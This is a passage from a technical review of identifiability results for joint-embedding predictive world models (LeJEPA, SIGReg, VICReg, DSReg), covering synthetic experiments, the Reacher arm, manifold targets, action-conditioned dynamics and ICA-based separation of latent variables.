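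They then increased the number of latent variables to 4,096 and compared SIGReg with VICReg and with InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss. The table gives the R² for reading the true variables from the observations or from the learned representation.

| Latent variables | Batch size | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.78 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.95 |
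| 64 | 256 | 0.74 | 0.99997 | 0.99997 | 0.65 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.9994 | – | – |

The failure at 4,096 dimensions came from the batch size. A batch of 256 points can't span 4,096 dimensions, so its statistics poorly estimate those of the full distribution. Quadrupling the batch size restored recovery, while quadrupling the number of random directions did not. Klindt and colleagues attribute InfoNCE's poor scores to the fixed width of its similarity function, which made the training signal vanish in high dimensions. VICReg's success is consistent with the proof, which requires only whitening when the latent variables are Gaussian.

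These scores show that training can find the optimum at scale, but the conditions were favorable. A linear probe on the raw observations already explained about three quarters of the variance. The encoder also had the same architecture as the inverse of the observation map, and Yang objects that this makes the inversion easy. Klindt and colleagues chose the matching architecture so that they could attribute any failure to the training rather than to a weak encoder. In a separate test with eight variables and an ordinary network, R² was still 0.987.

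To test the converse, they varied the latent distribution from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform. Recovery peaked at the Gaussian for all three losses. VICReg's recovery dropped sharply for heavy tails, while SIGReg's and InfoNCE's stayed high over a wider range of shapes. So linear recovery can still work when the latent distribution is moderately non-Gaussian, even though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

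They also computed the error bound for the trained encoders. It held in all but two runs, and they attributed those exceptions, both near zero, to sampling noise. The excess alignment loss predicted the recovery error much better than the covariance error did, since a representation can be perfectly white and still contain nothing useful.

### The Reacher arm

The most realistic test with known variables used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with shoulder and wrist joints. The encoder received 64 × 64 pixel images. In one condition, Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the theorem's Gaussian world. In the other, they took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm.

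They report R² for a linear formula that predicts the representation from the joint angles, and for another that predicts the angles from the representation.

| Training pairs | Angles to representation | Representation to angles |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Controller, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | shoulder 0.71, wrist −0.03 |
| Controller, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | shoulder 0.80, wrist 0.78 |
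| Controller, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | shoulder 0.55, wrist 0.77 |

A negative R² means the formula did worse on test images than always guessing the average. The paper's summary that R² never exceeds 0.5 on the controller's data refers to the first direction. An auditor with a linear probe cares about the second, where the best encoder scored about 0.8 for both joints. That is clearly worse than 0.95, but it still accounts for most of the variance.

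This comparison can't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian variables. The wrist's angles clustered near two positions, the joints moved at different speeds, and the shoulder could turn past the point where its angle wraps around, which requires a theory that covers curved state spaces. Both conditions also used test images with Gaussian-distributed angles, so the encoders trained on the controller's movements were tested on a different mix of poses from the one in their training data.

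Some runs also collapsed despite SIGReg. Without batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations, about 36% of the Reacher runs ended with outputs of zero variance.

Klindt and colleagues planned paths by drawing a straight line between the representations of a start frame and a goal frame, then matching each point on it to the nearest of 10,000 stored frames. Over 30 pairs of start and goal, the best Gaussian encoder's paths did not differ significantly in length from paths planned with the true angles. The best encoder trained on the controller's data gave longer, curved paths. Yang notes that the result also depends on how densely the stored frames cover the arm's positions.

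Klindt and colleagues conclude that training data should come from exploration resembling a random walk with equal movement in all directions. Yang replies that agents don't collect data that way. A developer could arrange such exploration for a small robot arm, but hardly for video gathered from the internet.

### Too few or too many coordinates

Nobody knows how many latent variables a real scene has, and Yang considered this perhaps the most consequential problem left unaddressed in the earlier version of Klindt and colleagues' paper. They have since added experiments in which the number of coordinates in the representation doesn't match the number of latent variables.

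With eight latent variables and four coordinates, the R² for reading all eight variables was 0.49. The encoder kept an almost exact copy of a four-dimensional subspace instead of compressing all eight variables. If cup and knife share a single coordinate, the encoder might therefore keep one of them, or a mixture such as (cup + knife)/√2, and lose the rest, but the theory doesn't determine which it keeps.

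When the representation had more coordinates than there were variables, the result depended on the observation map. In the eight-variable test, the extra coordinates added no new information in representations of up to 16 coordinates, but some runs with 32 or 64 lost a variable. In the two-variable spiral test, the encoder filled the extra coordinates with nonlinear functions of the two positions. With four coordinates, a linear probe still recovered the positions with an R² of 0.93, but the positions linearly explained only 64% of the representation. Someone inspecting the coordinates one by one could mistake the nonlinear functions for additional variables.

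The true number can be estimated without labels from the participation ratio,

(Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²,

where the v_i are the variances along the representation's principal axes. It equals the number of coordinates when all the variances are equal. In both tests it did so up to the true number of variables and then fell behind. With 12 coordinates for eight variables, for example, it stayed at 8. This is a useful check, but so far it rests on two synthetic Gaussian worlds.

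### Does a predictor reopen the gap?

The theorem covers LeJEPA, which has no predictor, whereas JEPAs for robots need one to take actions into account. Klindt and colleagues tried adding a linear or a nonlinear predictor in the eight-variable world. R² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a nonlinear one. The linear predictor learned to multiply the representation by almost exactly ρ, as it should. Klindt and colleagues say they have no proof that the predictive loss selects a rotation, and warn that a flexible predictor could in principle absorb a distortion of the representation.

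In their Gaussian world, the Hermite argument extends to this case. No predictor can do better than the average of h_i(z′) given the true z. For the degree-d part that average is ρ^d times the present value, so it explains a share ρ^(2d) of that part's variance. The prediction error of a coordinate is therefore at least

1 − (w₁ρ² + w₂ρ⁴ + w₃ρ⁶ + …),

which is smallest when the coordinate is linear. With ρ = 0.9 and 20% of the variance quadratic, the lowest possible error rises from 0.190 to 0.221, however flexible the predictor is.

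Replacing f with φ∘f worked at the start of this section because the loss there is zero. When the world is noisy and the representation has to stay white, distorting the representation makes the target harder to predict. If the cup and knife moved in a perfectly predictable way, a sufficiently flexible predictor could again reach zero loss with the spiral, and SIGReg wouldn't penalize it. The extension also assumes that training minimizes the loss over the encoder and predictor together. A stop-gradient changes that problem, so the argument doesn't directly apply to JEPAs that use one.

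### Ordinary photographs

The true latent variables behind photographs are not known, so Klindt and colleagues instead used ImageNet-X, which labels images for factors such as pose, colour, pattern and background, and trained linear probes to detect each factor. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over the nine factors with more than 1,000 balanced examples. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Encoder | Accuracy |
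|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.677 |
| DINOv2 | 0.656 |
| DINOv3 | 0.645 |
| iBOT | 0.628 |
| DINO | 0.589 |
| Untrained network | 0.545 |
| Raw pixels | 0.533 |

LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT had the same architecture, data and training schedule, and LeJEPA scored highest on eight of the nine factors. But its lead may partly reflect the choice to use 64 dimensions for every probe. LeJEPA's complete output, on which its loss acts, has 64 dimensions, whereas DINO and iBOT の768-dimensional representations had to be reduced to their first 64 principal components. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this discards proportionally more information from DINO and iBOT.

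An accuracy of 0.677 is also modest for a yes-or-no question. The result shows that these factors are somewhat easier to read out linearly, but it can't confirm that LeJEPA recovered the variables behind the images, because the labels are human judgments about a photograph and needn't correspond to independent Gaussian variables.

### Can anyone check that the world is Gaussian?

SIGReg makes the representation approximately Gaussian however the world's latent variables are distributed, so a Gaussian representation is not evidence that those variables are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone can't show whether they are, but reply that observations can't confirm classical ICA's assumption of non-Gaussian variables either. They also give two reasons for assuming a Gaussian, which they call "arguments rather than evidence": assuming a Gaussian adds the least information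 beyond a given mean and covariance, and variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian.

They also say that their error bound doesn't need these arguments. The bound allows for an encoder that falls short of the optimum, but it still assumes the same Gaussian world as the main theorem. For non-Gaussian worlds, the evidence comes from the distribution experiment and the Reacher arm.

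Whether a variable is Gaussian also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the logarithm of an object's size follows the process in the theorem, but the size itself doesn't, LeJEPA's guarantee applies to the logarithm. A linear probe can then recover log size exactly, but not size in centimetres. An auditor who doesn't know the right scale should try several before concluding that a model doesn't represent the variable.

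## Does the guarantee survive in worlds that are curved or driven by actions?

The theorem for LeJEPA covers latent variables that range over a flat space and drift at random. A Reacher arm moved by a controller meets neither condition, because its shoulder can turn full circle and the controller determines each movement. Two papers from 2026 extend the theory, one to latent variables on curved surfaces and the other to worlds where an agent acts.

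### An angle is not a position on a line

Suppose the knife stays in one place but can spin, so its latent variable is the direction θ of its blade. Directions of 1 and 359 degrees are almost the same, although the numbers are far apart. An encoder with one continuous coordinate can't distinguish every direction, because the coordinate has to return to its starting value after a full turn and so must have the same value for some different directions. Two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are enough, and together they trace a circle.

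SIGReg penalizes that circle because its target is a Gaussian cloud that fills the plane. VICReg does not penalize the circle if all directions are equally common, because √2 cos θ and √2 sin θ are then uncorrelated and have unit variance, and VICReg checks only those two properties.

*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) considers latent states that lie on a curved surface, or manifold. A single angle lies on a circle, a viewing direction on a sphere, and the angles of an arm's two joints on a torus, which combines two circles. The second member of a positive pair comes from a diffusion, in which the state takes many tiny random steps along the surface, with a drift towards denser regions that keeps the overall distribution unchanged. In a flat Gaussian world, this is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process of the earlier theorem. On a circle where all directions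 are equally common, there is no drift. The learner minimizes the alignment loss, but its representations must now lie on the same surface as the latent variables and have the same distribution.

### When the coordinates are the slowest functions

Nicollier and colleagues call a world linearly admissible if it meets three conditions, all with the same positive number λ. First, the density at a point z must be proportional to exp(−λ‖z‖²/2), which is uniform on a surface at constant distance from the origin. Second, random steps along a curved surface shift slightly, on average, toward the inner side of the bend, and the rate of this shift must equal −λ times the part of z that is perpendicular to the surface. Third, the coordinates of z and their weighted sums must be the slowest-changing functions of the state, with no nonlinear function changing equally slowly.

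The first two conditions ensure that the average of z′ given z is ρz, where ρ = exp(−λt) and t is how long the diffusion runs. The third ensures that any nonlinear encoder has a higher alignment loss. In an admissible world, the optimal encoders are therefore exactly the rotations and reflections that map the surface onto itself.

A uniform sphere qualifies because its radius is constant, the average shift points to the centre by symmetry, and its three coordinates are the slowest functions. Klindt and colleagues proved that only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery in a flat space with additive noise, so the sphere doesn't contradict their result. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* had already shown that a uniform sphere allows orthogonal recovery with a contrastive loss.

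The circle shows how the argument works. With η a standard Gaussian, the angle moves to θ′ = θ + √(2t) η, and averaging over the noise gives

E[cos kθ′ | θ] = exp(−k²t) cos kθ.

On a circle of radius 1, λ is 1 and ρ = exp(−t), so cos θ shrinks by a factor of ρ and cos 2θ by a factor of ρ⁴. An encoder that doubles the angle still has uniform output on the circle, so matching the distribution doesn't rule it out. But it gives opposite directions the same representation, so the blade can't be distinguished from the handle. The alignment loss does rule it out. At ρ = 0.9, the loss is 2 − 2 × 0.656 = 0.69 for an encoder that doubles the angle and 0.20 for one that keeps it.

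How far an imperfect encoder can stray depends on the slowest nonlinear function. If that function shrinks by ρ_nl and the loss is ε above its minimum, the mean square of the representation's nonlinear part is at most

ε / (2(ρ − ρ_nl)).

In the Gaussian world, ρ_nl equals ρ², which gives the first term of Klindt and colleagues' bound. The table uses ρ = 0.9 and the excess loss of 0.036 from the earlier Gaussian example, and sets the total variance to 1 in each world.

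| World | ρ_nl | Bound on the nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one variable | ρ² = 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Sphere | ρ³ = 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Circle | ρ⁴ = 0.66 | 0.07 |

The Gaussian does worse partly because its points lie at varying distances from the origin, so the squared distance is a slow nonlinear function. On a sphere, it is constant. The sphere's advantage fades as the dimension grows. A torus lacks this advantage because multiplying a coordinate of one circle by a coordinate of the other gives a function that shrinks by ρ². The torus is also admissible only if its circles have equal radii, which for an arm means both joints wander equally fast.

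### Giving the representation the wrong shape

Nicollier and colleagues rendered three worlds as images: a robot with Gaussian horizontal and vertical positions, a model rabbit seen from uniformly random directions, and the Reacher arm with uniformly random joint angles. For each world, they trained encoders towards a Gaussian, a sphere and a torus, replacing SIGReg with a penalty suited to each shape. They chose the penalty's weight using the true latent variables, so the results for each target are close to its best. The table gives R² for predicting the true state from the representation.

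| World | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot position (Gaussian) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Rabbit (sphere) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Arm (torus) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 in 5 of 10 runs |

The matching shape scored highest every time, but a shortage of coordinates explains the lower scores in three of the six mismatches. The Gaussian target had two coordinates, while a point on the sphere has three and a point on the torus has four, all with equal variance. A linear probe on two coordinates can therefore explain at most 2/3 of the sphere's variance and 2/4 of the torus's. A probe on the sphere target's three coordinates can explain at most 3/4 of the torus's variance. The measured scores of 0.669, 0.493 and 0.737 are almost exactly these maximums. In the other three mismatches the target had more coordinates than needed, so the lower scores there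 are better evidence that the wrong shape itself reduces the score.

The Gaussian encoder for the rabbit was also an almost perfectly linear function of the true direction, with an R² of 0.997. Projecting the sphere onto a flat plane would give the same result, but the projection keeps only two coordinates and merges each point on the near half with a point on the far half. An auditor could therefore find a clean linear representation in which some opposite views are identical.

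A second experiment gave the Gaussian target enough coordinates. The latent state was a point on a product of two spheres, which set the starting positions of two interacting particles, and the encoder saw only a later stretch of their movement. With 128 latent dimensions, the matching target reached an R² of 0.967, while the Gaussian reached 0.795 with SIGReg and 0.846 with another regularizer. The choice of regularizer therefore accounts for some of the difference, but the matching target scored higher than both Gaussian versions at every number of latent dimensions tested.

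Knowing the right shape doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. Five of the ten matched torus runs failed, with an average R² of 0.60. Nicollier and colleagues suspect that these encoders learned only one of the two angles and got stuck. The failed runs had a higher alignment loss, 0.093 on average against 0.052, so a developer could have rejected them without labels. In a separate test on the rabbit, recovery was high only when both the alignment loss and the distribution penalty came close to their ideal values. But the ideal alignment loss depends on ρ, which the experimenters set and a developer working with real video would have to estimate.

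Another option is to prescribe no shape. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) prevents collapse by training a second network to infer the agent's action from the representations before and after a step, which would be impossible if the encoder had collapsed. In one test, each action moved a single dot across an empty canvas. The encoder had 64 coordinates, but almost all the variation lay along two directions, and the dot's positions formed a nearly square grid that nobody had specified. The method has no identifiability theorem for continuous states and actions, and because the dot's world is flat, this test doesn't show whether the method would find a circle or a torus.

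### Learning what an action does

The planning theorem for LeJEPA assumed that the planner already had the correct rule for how actions change the state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when training can supply that rule. In their world,

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ,

where a is the action, the matrices A and B give the effects of the present state and the action, and ξ is Gaussian noise. The states are standard Gaussian, and a policy, the rule by which the data-collecting agent acted, produces actions that are jointly Gaussian with them. The learner predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, and keeps its representations standard Gaussian.

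Recovering the state requires every latent variable to be predictable enough. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. The smallest eigenvalue of R must exceed the square of its largest. Otherwise, a nonlinear function of the most predictable variable may be easier to predict than the least predictable variable. Unequal speeds caused the same problem for LeJEPA.

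Knowing the action can raise a variable's predictability above the threshold. Suppose 90% of the variance in the cup's next position is predictable, so the threshold is 81%. If the knife's next position is 0.3 times its old position plus 0.9 times a random push, the old position alone predicts only 9% of the variance, but the old position and the push together predict 90%.

Recovering the effect of each action requires something else. Given the state, the action must still vary in every direction. If both conditions hold, every optimal solution has h(z) = Qz, with Q a rotation or reflection, and its predictor is

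q(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa.

The formula holds for every state and action, including rare ones, because a Gaussian with full coverage gives some probability to every region. Real robots have bounded actions, so their data wouldn't justify extending the formula to every state and action.

### Accurate predictions, wrong consequences

Suppose the cup's next position is 0.9z + 0.4a plus noise, and the robot always pushes it back towards the middle with a = −z. In the recorded data the average next position is then 0.5z. The predictor (0.5 + c)z + ca fits these data equally well for any c. The table compares the true value, c = 0.4, with two alternatives when the cup is at 1.

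| Predictor | Push of −1, as recorded | No push | Push of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9z + 0.4a (true) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1z − 0.4a | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The second predictor ignores the push, and the third gets its direction wrong. All three have the same loss on the recorded data, and their shared encoder can represent the cup's position perfectly. Testing only how well a probe reads the position would miss both errors.

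A predictor that never receives the action learns only the average outcome under the policy, which here is 0.5z. It stays accurate as long as the robot keeps pushing the same way.

Some randomness in the pushes makes the true effect identifiable, though possibly just barely. Suppose the push varies around its usual value with a standard deviation of 0.1. A predictor that gets the direction wrong but is right on average has an error of 0.8 per unit of unexpected push. This adds 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.0064 to an unavoidable loss of about 0.75, a difference that is easy to miss. With a standard deviation of 1, the same predictor would add 0.64, a hundred times as much.

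Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. If σ² is the variance of the action given the state, in the direction where it varies least, then some predictor has an excess loss of δ on the recorded policy but an error of δ/σ² under broader actions. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor. They also bound the error of imperfectly trained models, but the bound contains unspecified constants, so an auditor can't use it to turn a measured loss into a guarantee.

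Collecting more of the same data is an inefficient remedy when the state nearly determines the action. In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show for a similar linear model that information about an action's effect grows with the number of samples times σ², the variance of the action given the state. A hundred samples at σ = 0.1 carry as much information as one sample at σ = 1, and at σ = 0 no number of samples is enough.

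Even full coverage leaves counterfactual questions open. If a hidden gust moves the cup to 0.7 instead of the expected 0.5, we might ask where the cup would have gone with the same gust and a push of +1. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened can't answer this by itself, because it predicts an average over gusts. When the gust and the push act as separate forces, we can approximate the answer well by adding the predicted difference between the pushes to the observed outcome, which gives 0.7 + (1.3 − 0.5) = 1.5. This still requires the right value for the effect of the push.

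### Tests of coverage and planning

Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on worlds with two latent variables, two-dimensional actions and four nonlinear observation maps, including a spiral. They first kept the actions fully random and varied how predictable the weaker latent direction was. Errors in both the state and the action effects fell smoothly as that direction became more predictable, with no jump at the theorem's threshold. So the theorem's condition is sufficient for recovery, but recovery worsens only gradually when the condition isn't met.

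Next they varied σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of the actions fixed. At σ = 0 the models predicted the outcomes of the policy's actions well but those of other actions badly, because they had learned only the combined effect of state and policy, as in the cup example. Raising σ improved the predictions for other actions and separated the effects of A and B. The state representation remained accurate throughout. Because the test actions came from one fixed distribution, these results support the trend in the theorem but not the exact factor 1/σ².

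The planning test gave each model 210 candidate action sequences, each repeating one action for six steps, and selected the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal. The error was averaged over 180 goals that at least one candidate could reach exactly, so a perfect model would have scored zero. When the training actions varied little, the selected plans often ended far from where the model predicted, but with ample variation the error was nearly zero.

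These tests match the theory's assumptions closely. The theory requires linear dynamics, an exactly Gaussian representation and an invertible observation map, so a single observation has to reveal the whole state. A photograph of a sliding cup doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't show the cup's speed. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it guarantees recovery of only the average effect of an action, not the full distribution of outcomes.

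Larger models show a similar gap. Wu and colleagues studied LeWorldModel, a JEPA for control that uses SIGReg and takes actions as input. In a two-room navigation task, a linear probe on its predicted representations recovered the state with an R² of 0.91, but the R² for the difference between the outcomes of two actions was −0.10, worse than a constant guess. To improve this, they restored the simulator to a recorded state, tried a second action there, and trained the model on the difference between the outcomes. Together with a term that preserves information about the previous state, these "forks" raised the R² for this difference to 0.69. With LeWorldModel's encoder frozen, forks alone raised it only from 0.01 to 0.21, so much of the improvement depended on changing the representation too. In a cube-moving task, the full method reached only 0.06.

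Total prediction error can hide the problem. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the predicted and real outcomes of 300 action sequences from the same start. The study split each model's error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting the part that differed improved the ranking of the sequences more. But in a separate test of LeWorldModel on two tasks, correcting the common part had the larger effect.

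### What the designer has to know first

The designer chooses the shape of the representation before training, so the guarantee requires knowing which latent variables are angles, which are positions, and how many there are of each. An engineer can supply this information for a robot arm, but nobody can supply it for video from the internet.

The auditor needs the same knowledge to choose a probe. Suppose a representation contains cos θ and sin θ exactly, and all angles θ are equally common. A linear probe for θ itself, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, has an R² of only 0.61, because no weighted sum of sine and cosine can jump where the angle wraps around. Linear probes for the sine and cosine have an R² of 1.

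Coverage is easier to check, because the developer usually has a record of the actions and can predict each one from the representation, then measure how much variation is left in every direction. But this check assumes that the encoder has kept everything the policy responded to. If the robot steers the cup away from the knife and the encoder has discarded information about the knife, pushes that the policy fully determined will look random, and coverage will seem better than it is. Developers may also want more variety in the actions than this theorem requires, since *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses the extra variety to separate individual variables.

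Task success is a poor measure of whether a model has learned the effects of actions. Wu and colleagues deliberately added errors when restoring their simulator's starting state, up to 8.7 times the size of an action's typical effect. Planning success stayed within 7 percentage points of its level with exact restoration, but the model's worst error on action effects rose from 0.22 to 6.66.

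## Can individual variables be separated from the mixture that remains?

Both objectives can leave the variables mixed even when their theorems apply. LeJEPA recovers Gaussian latent variables up to a rotation, and Roeder and colleagues showed that language models with the same predictions can have final layers that differ by any invertible matrix. A linear probe trained with labels can undo such a mixture, but an auditor without labels needs another way to tell which direction represents the cup and which represents the knife. Clues might come from the shape of the representation's distribution, how each variable affects the observations, or an agent's actions.

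### Running ICA on a trained representation

The simplest approach is to train the model as usual and then apply linear ICA to its representations. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues study when this gives a reproducible answer. They call a model statistically identifiable if any two optimal encoders f and f′ agree up to a simple transformation t, so that ‖f(x) − t(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for practically every input x. Structural identifiability is a stronger property that requires the encoder to agree, up to the same kind of transformation, with the variables that generated the data.

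Their first theorem covers layers before the last one. Suppose two networks compute identical outputs, and let g be the part of a network between the layer of interest and the output. If g stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then under some smoothness conditions the two layers agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

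where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the number of coordinates. The proof follows a point from one network's layer forward to the shared output and then back into the other network's layer. Both steps nearly preserve distances, so the combined map does too, and such a map is always close to a rigid motion.

The bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, meaning that the later layers preserve distances to within 0.14%. Ordinary networks are unlikely to come close to that. The theorem is more useful for predicting that networks agree better when their later layers distort distances less. Nelson and colleagues confirmed this in small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where they could control the distortion through the activation function.

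Their extension to language models also has a gap. The theorem requires identical outputs, but they treat the final layer as the output, and the final layers of equivalent language models agree only up to multiplication by a matrix. The two small models that predicted "left", "right" and "floor" are a counterexample. If g is the identity map, then L is 0, and the theorem would imply that the two models' final layers are rigid copies of each other. But two contexts were 90 degrees apart in one model and 135 degrees apart in the other. We can repair the argument by treating the token scores, centred in each context, as the output, but then the unembedding must also nearly preserve distances.

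A second theorem covers the ICA step. If two representations agree up to a matrix, with error ε, whitening reduces the matrix to a rotation, and ICA then determines the axes. The resulting coordinates, which need not be meaningful, agree up to order and sign, with error at most Kε + K′ε². The constants depend on how sharply ICA's objective peaks at its optimum.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of separately trained models. The table gives the average distance between the two models' representations of the same input, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

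| Models | Coordinates matched one to one | Matched after ICA | Best rotation | Best matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia language models, 160 million parameters | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

ICA achieved 25% of the best rotation's improvement for Pythia, 40% for the classifiers, and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Even the best matrix left Pythia with 60% of its original error, so a linear map related the two language models' final layers only loosely. The language-model test used only final layers.

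### When ICA finds the world's variables

Nelson and colleagues assume that the variables that generated the data are independent and non-Gaussian, that the observation map nearly preserves distances, and that an autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Under these assumptions, ICA on the autoencoder's representation approximately recovers each variable. A white square sliding across a black image satisfies the distance condition because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the condition holds only loosely.

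On four image data sets with known factors, ICA raised a plain autoencoder's average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65. Modularity measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. But on photographs of a real robot setup, ICA scored 0.44 and one of the specialised methods scored 0.51. These are best-case scores because the researchers used the true factors to choose each model's settings.

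Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists use such images to see the effects of disrupting a gene, but differences between experiments and instruments can hide them. The team trained decision trees to distinguish cells with a disrupted gene from controls, and tested them on plates of cells that the trees hadn't seen. For the gene MTOR, the score (0.5 is chance) was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. With a random rotation of the whitened representation, it was 0.679.

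ICA helped for all six genes. The random rotation contains the same information as the ICA version, so the difference must come from the choice of axes. This choice matters to decision trees because they split on one coordinate at a time. Whitening helped more than ICA for every gene. The result shows that the new axes are useful, but it can't confirm that each one is a real biological factor because the true biological variables are unknown.

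### Why ICA fails where LeJEPA's theorem holds

ICA needs non-Gaussian variables, but LeJEPA's theorem requires Gaussian ones, so ICA can't separate the variables when the theorem's conditions hold exactly. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues applied FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, to rotated Gaussian variables. The MCC was 0.65 before FastICA and 0.64 after it. Starting with non-Gaussian variables doesn't solve the problem, because SIGReg pushes the representation towards a Gaussian.

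The Gaussian target causes the conflict, not latent prediction itself. Suppose the cup and knife positions, a and b, diffuse independently at the same speed, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the encoder only has to whiten its coordinates, as in VICReg. The best encoder is then a rotation of √2 sin(πa/2) and √2 sin(πb/2), the slowest functions of the two positions. Each has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, but their 45-degree mixture has −0.75, so ICA can separate them. In this example, giving up exactly linear recovery makes it possible to recover each position separately, up to a slight curve.

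### Dependency footprints

Zheng and colleagues keep the Gaussian world and look for the axes in the observations instead. They define a latent variable's dependency footprint as the set of observed variables that it affects in at least some states of the world. For example, suppose three sensors report

x₁ = a, x₂ = a + b²/2, x₃ = b.

The cup's footprint is sensors 1 and 2, and the knife's is sensors 2 and 3. Suppose LeJEPA has learned h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2. The table shows how fast each sensor's reading changes with each variable. These derivatives make up the Jacobian matrix.

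| Sensor | Cup, a | Knife, b | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| x₂ | 1 | b | 0.71(1 + b) | 0.71(1 − b) |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The Jacobian has four entries that aren't always zero for the true variables, and six for the learned ones. Any rotation that mixes cup and knife gives six. So we can recover the cup and knife, up to order and sign, by searching for the rotation that gives the fewest such entries.

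Zheng and colleagues prove that this works for any number of variables, provided that the representation is already a rotation of the true variables and two further conditions hold. The first, Structural Diversity, requires that no two latent variables have the same footprint. A coordinate that mixes several variables affects everything that any of them affects. We can pair each mixed coordinate with a different variable from its mixture, and replacing the coordinate with that variable never increases the count. At least one of the mixed variables has a footprint that doesn't contain any other's. The coordinate paired with that variable also includes a second one, which must affect something that the first does not, so replacing this coordinate reduces the count.

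The second condition rules out cancellation. Suppose only two sensors exist, reporting a and a + b. The true variables give three nonzero entries. But a + b equals √2h₁, so the second sensor doesn't depend on h₂, and the mixed coordinates also give three. To prevent this, the derivatives of each observation with respect to the variables that affect it must not satisfy any fixed linear relation. The b² term ensures this in the three-sensor example. In simulations that blended linear and nonlinear observation maps, a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough to raise the MCC above 0.9.

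One footprint may contain another, which earlier theorems of this kind didn't allow. For example, lighting might affect every pixel, while the cup affects only some. But if two footprints are identical, rotating the two variables into each other leaves the count unchanged. In tests of this case, the algorithm almost perfectly recovered the plane that the two variables span but couldn't find the axes within it.

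### Estimating the footprints

Nobody knows the true observation map, so the DSReg algorithm estimates its derivatives:

1. Train the encoder, whiten its representations and freeze it.
2. Pick a sample of representations as anchors, and find each anchor's nearest neighbours.
3. Around each anchor, fit a linear regression that predicts the observations from the representation. Its coefficients B estimate the local Jacobian.
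4. Find the rotation R that minimises the sum of the absolute entries of BRᵀ, averaged over the anchors.

The method uses the sum of absolute values instead of the count of nonzero entries because gradient descent can minimise the sum. In the three-sensor example, the sum averages 3.80 for the true variables and 4.48 for the 45-degree mixture. But it depends on how large the entries are, so it is sometimes lower for a slightly mixed rotation than for the true variables. For this reason, the average MCC was 0.90 instead of 1 in one test with exact derivatives. Each regression needs more neighbours than the representation has coordinates, but Zheng and colleagues ran the method with 8,192 coordinates on a single graphics processor.

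Steps 2 to 4 do not use latent prediction. Latent prediction produces a representation that is linear in the latent variables, and any other method that produced one would work as well. The information that separates the variables comes from the observations. DSReg has no decoder, but its regressions predict pixels from the representation, at least locally. DSReg's success is therefore not evidence that predicting representations separates variables better than predicting tokens.

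### How well it works

Before moving to images, Zheng and colleagues trained encoders on synthetic data in which each variable's footprint contained the next one's. DSReg recovered the variables almost perfectly at every size they tried.

| Images | Latent variables | R² | MCC with LeJEPA alone | MCC after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured parts that vary in brightness | 8 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
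| Objects that each move in their own lane | 8 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 3DShapes | 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| dSprites | 5 | about 0.53 | – | 0.60 |

A rotation loses no information, so R² is the same before and after it. An auditor may find a second test more useful, in which the researchers used a few labelled examples to choose one coordinate per variable and fit a straight line to it. In the lane scenes, this gave an R² of −0.14 with LeJEPA alone and 0.90 after DSReg.

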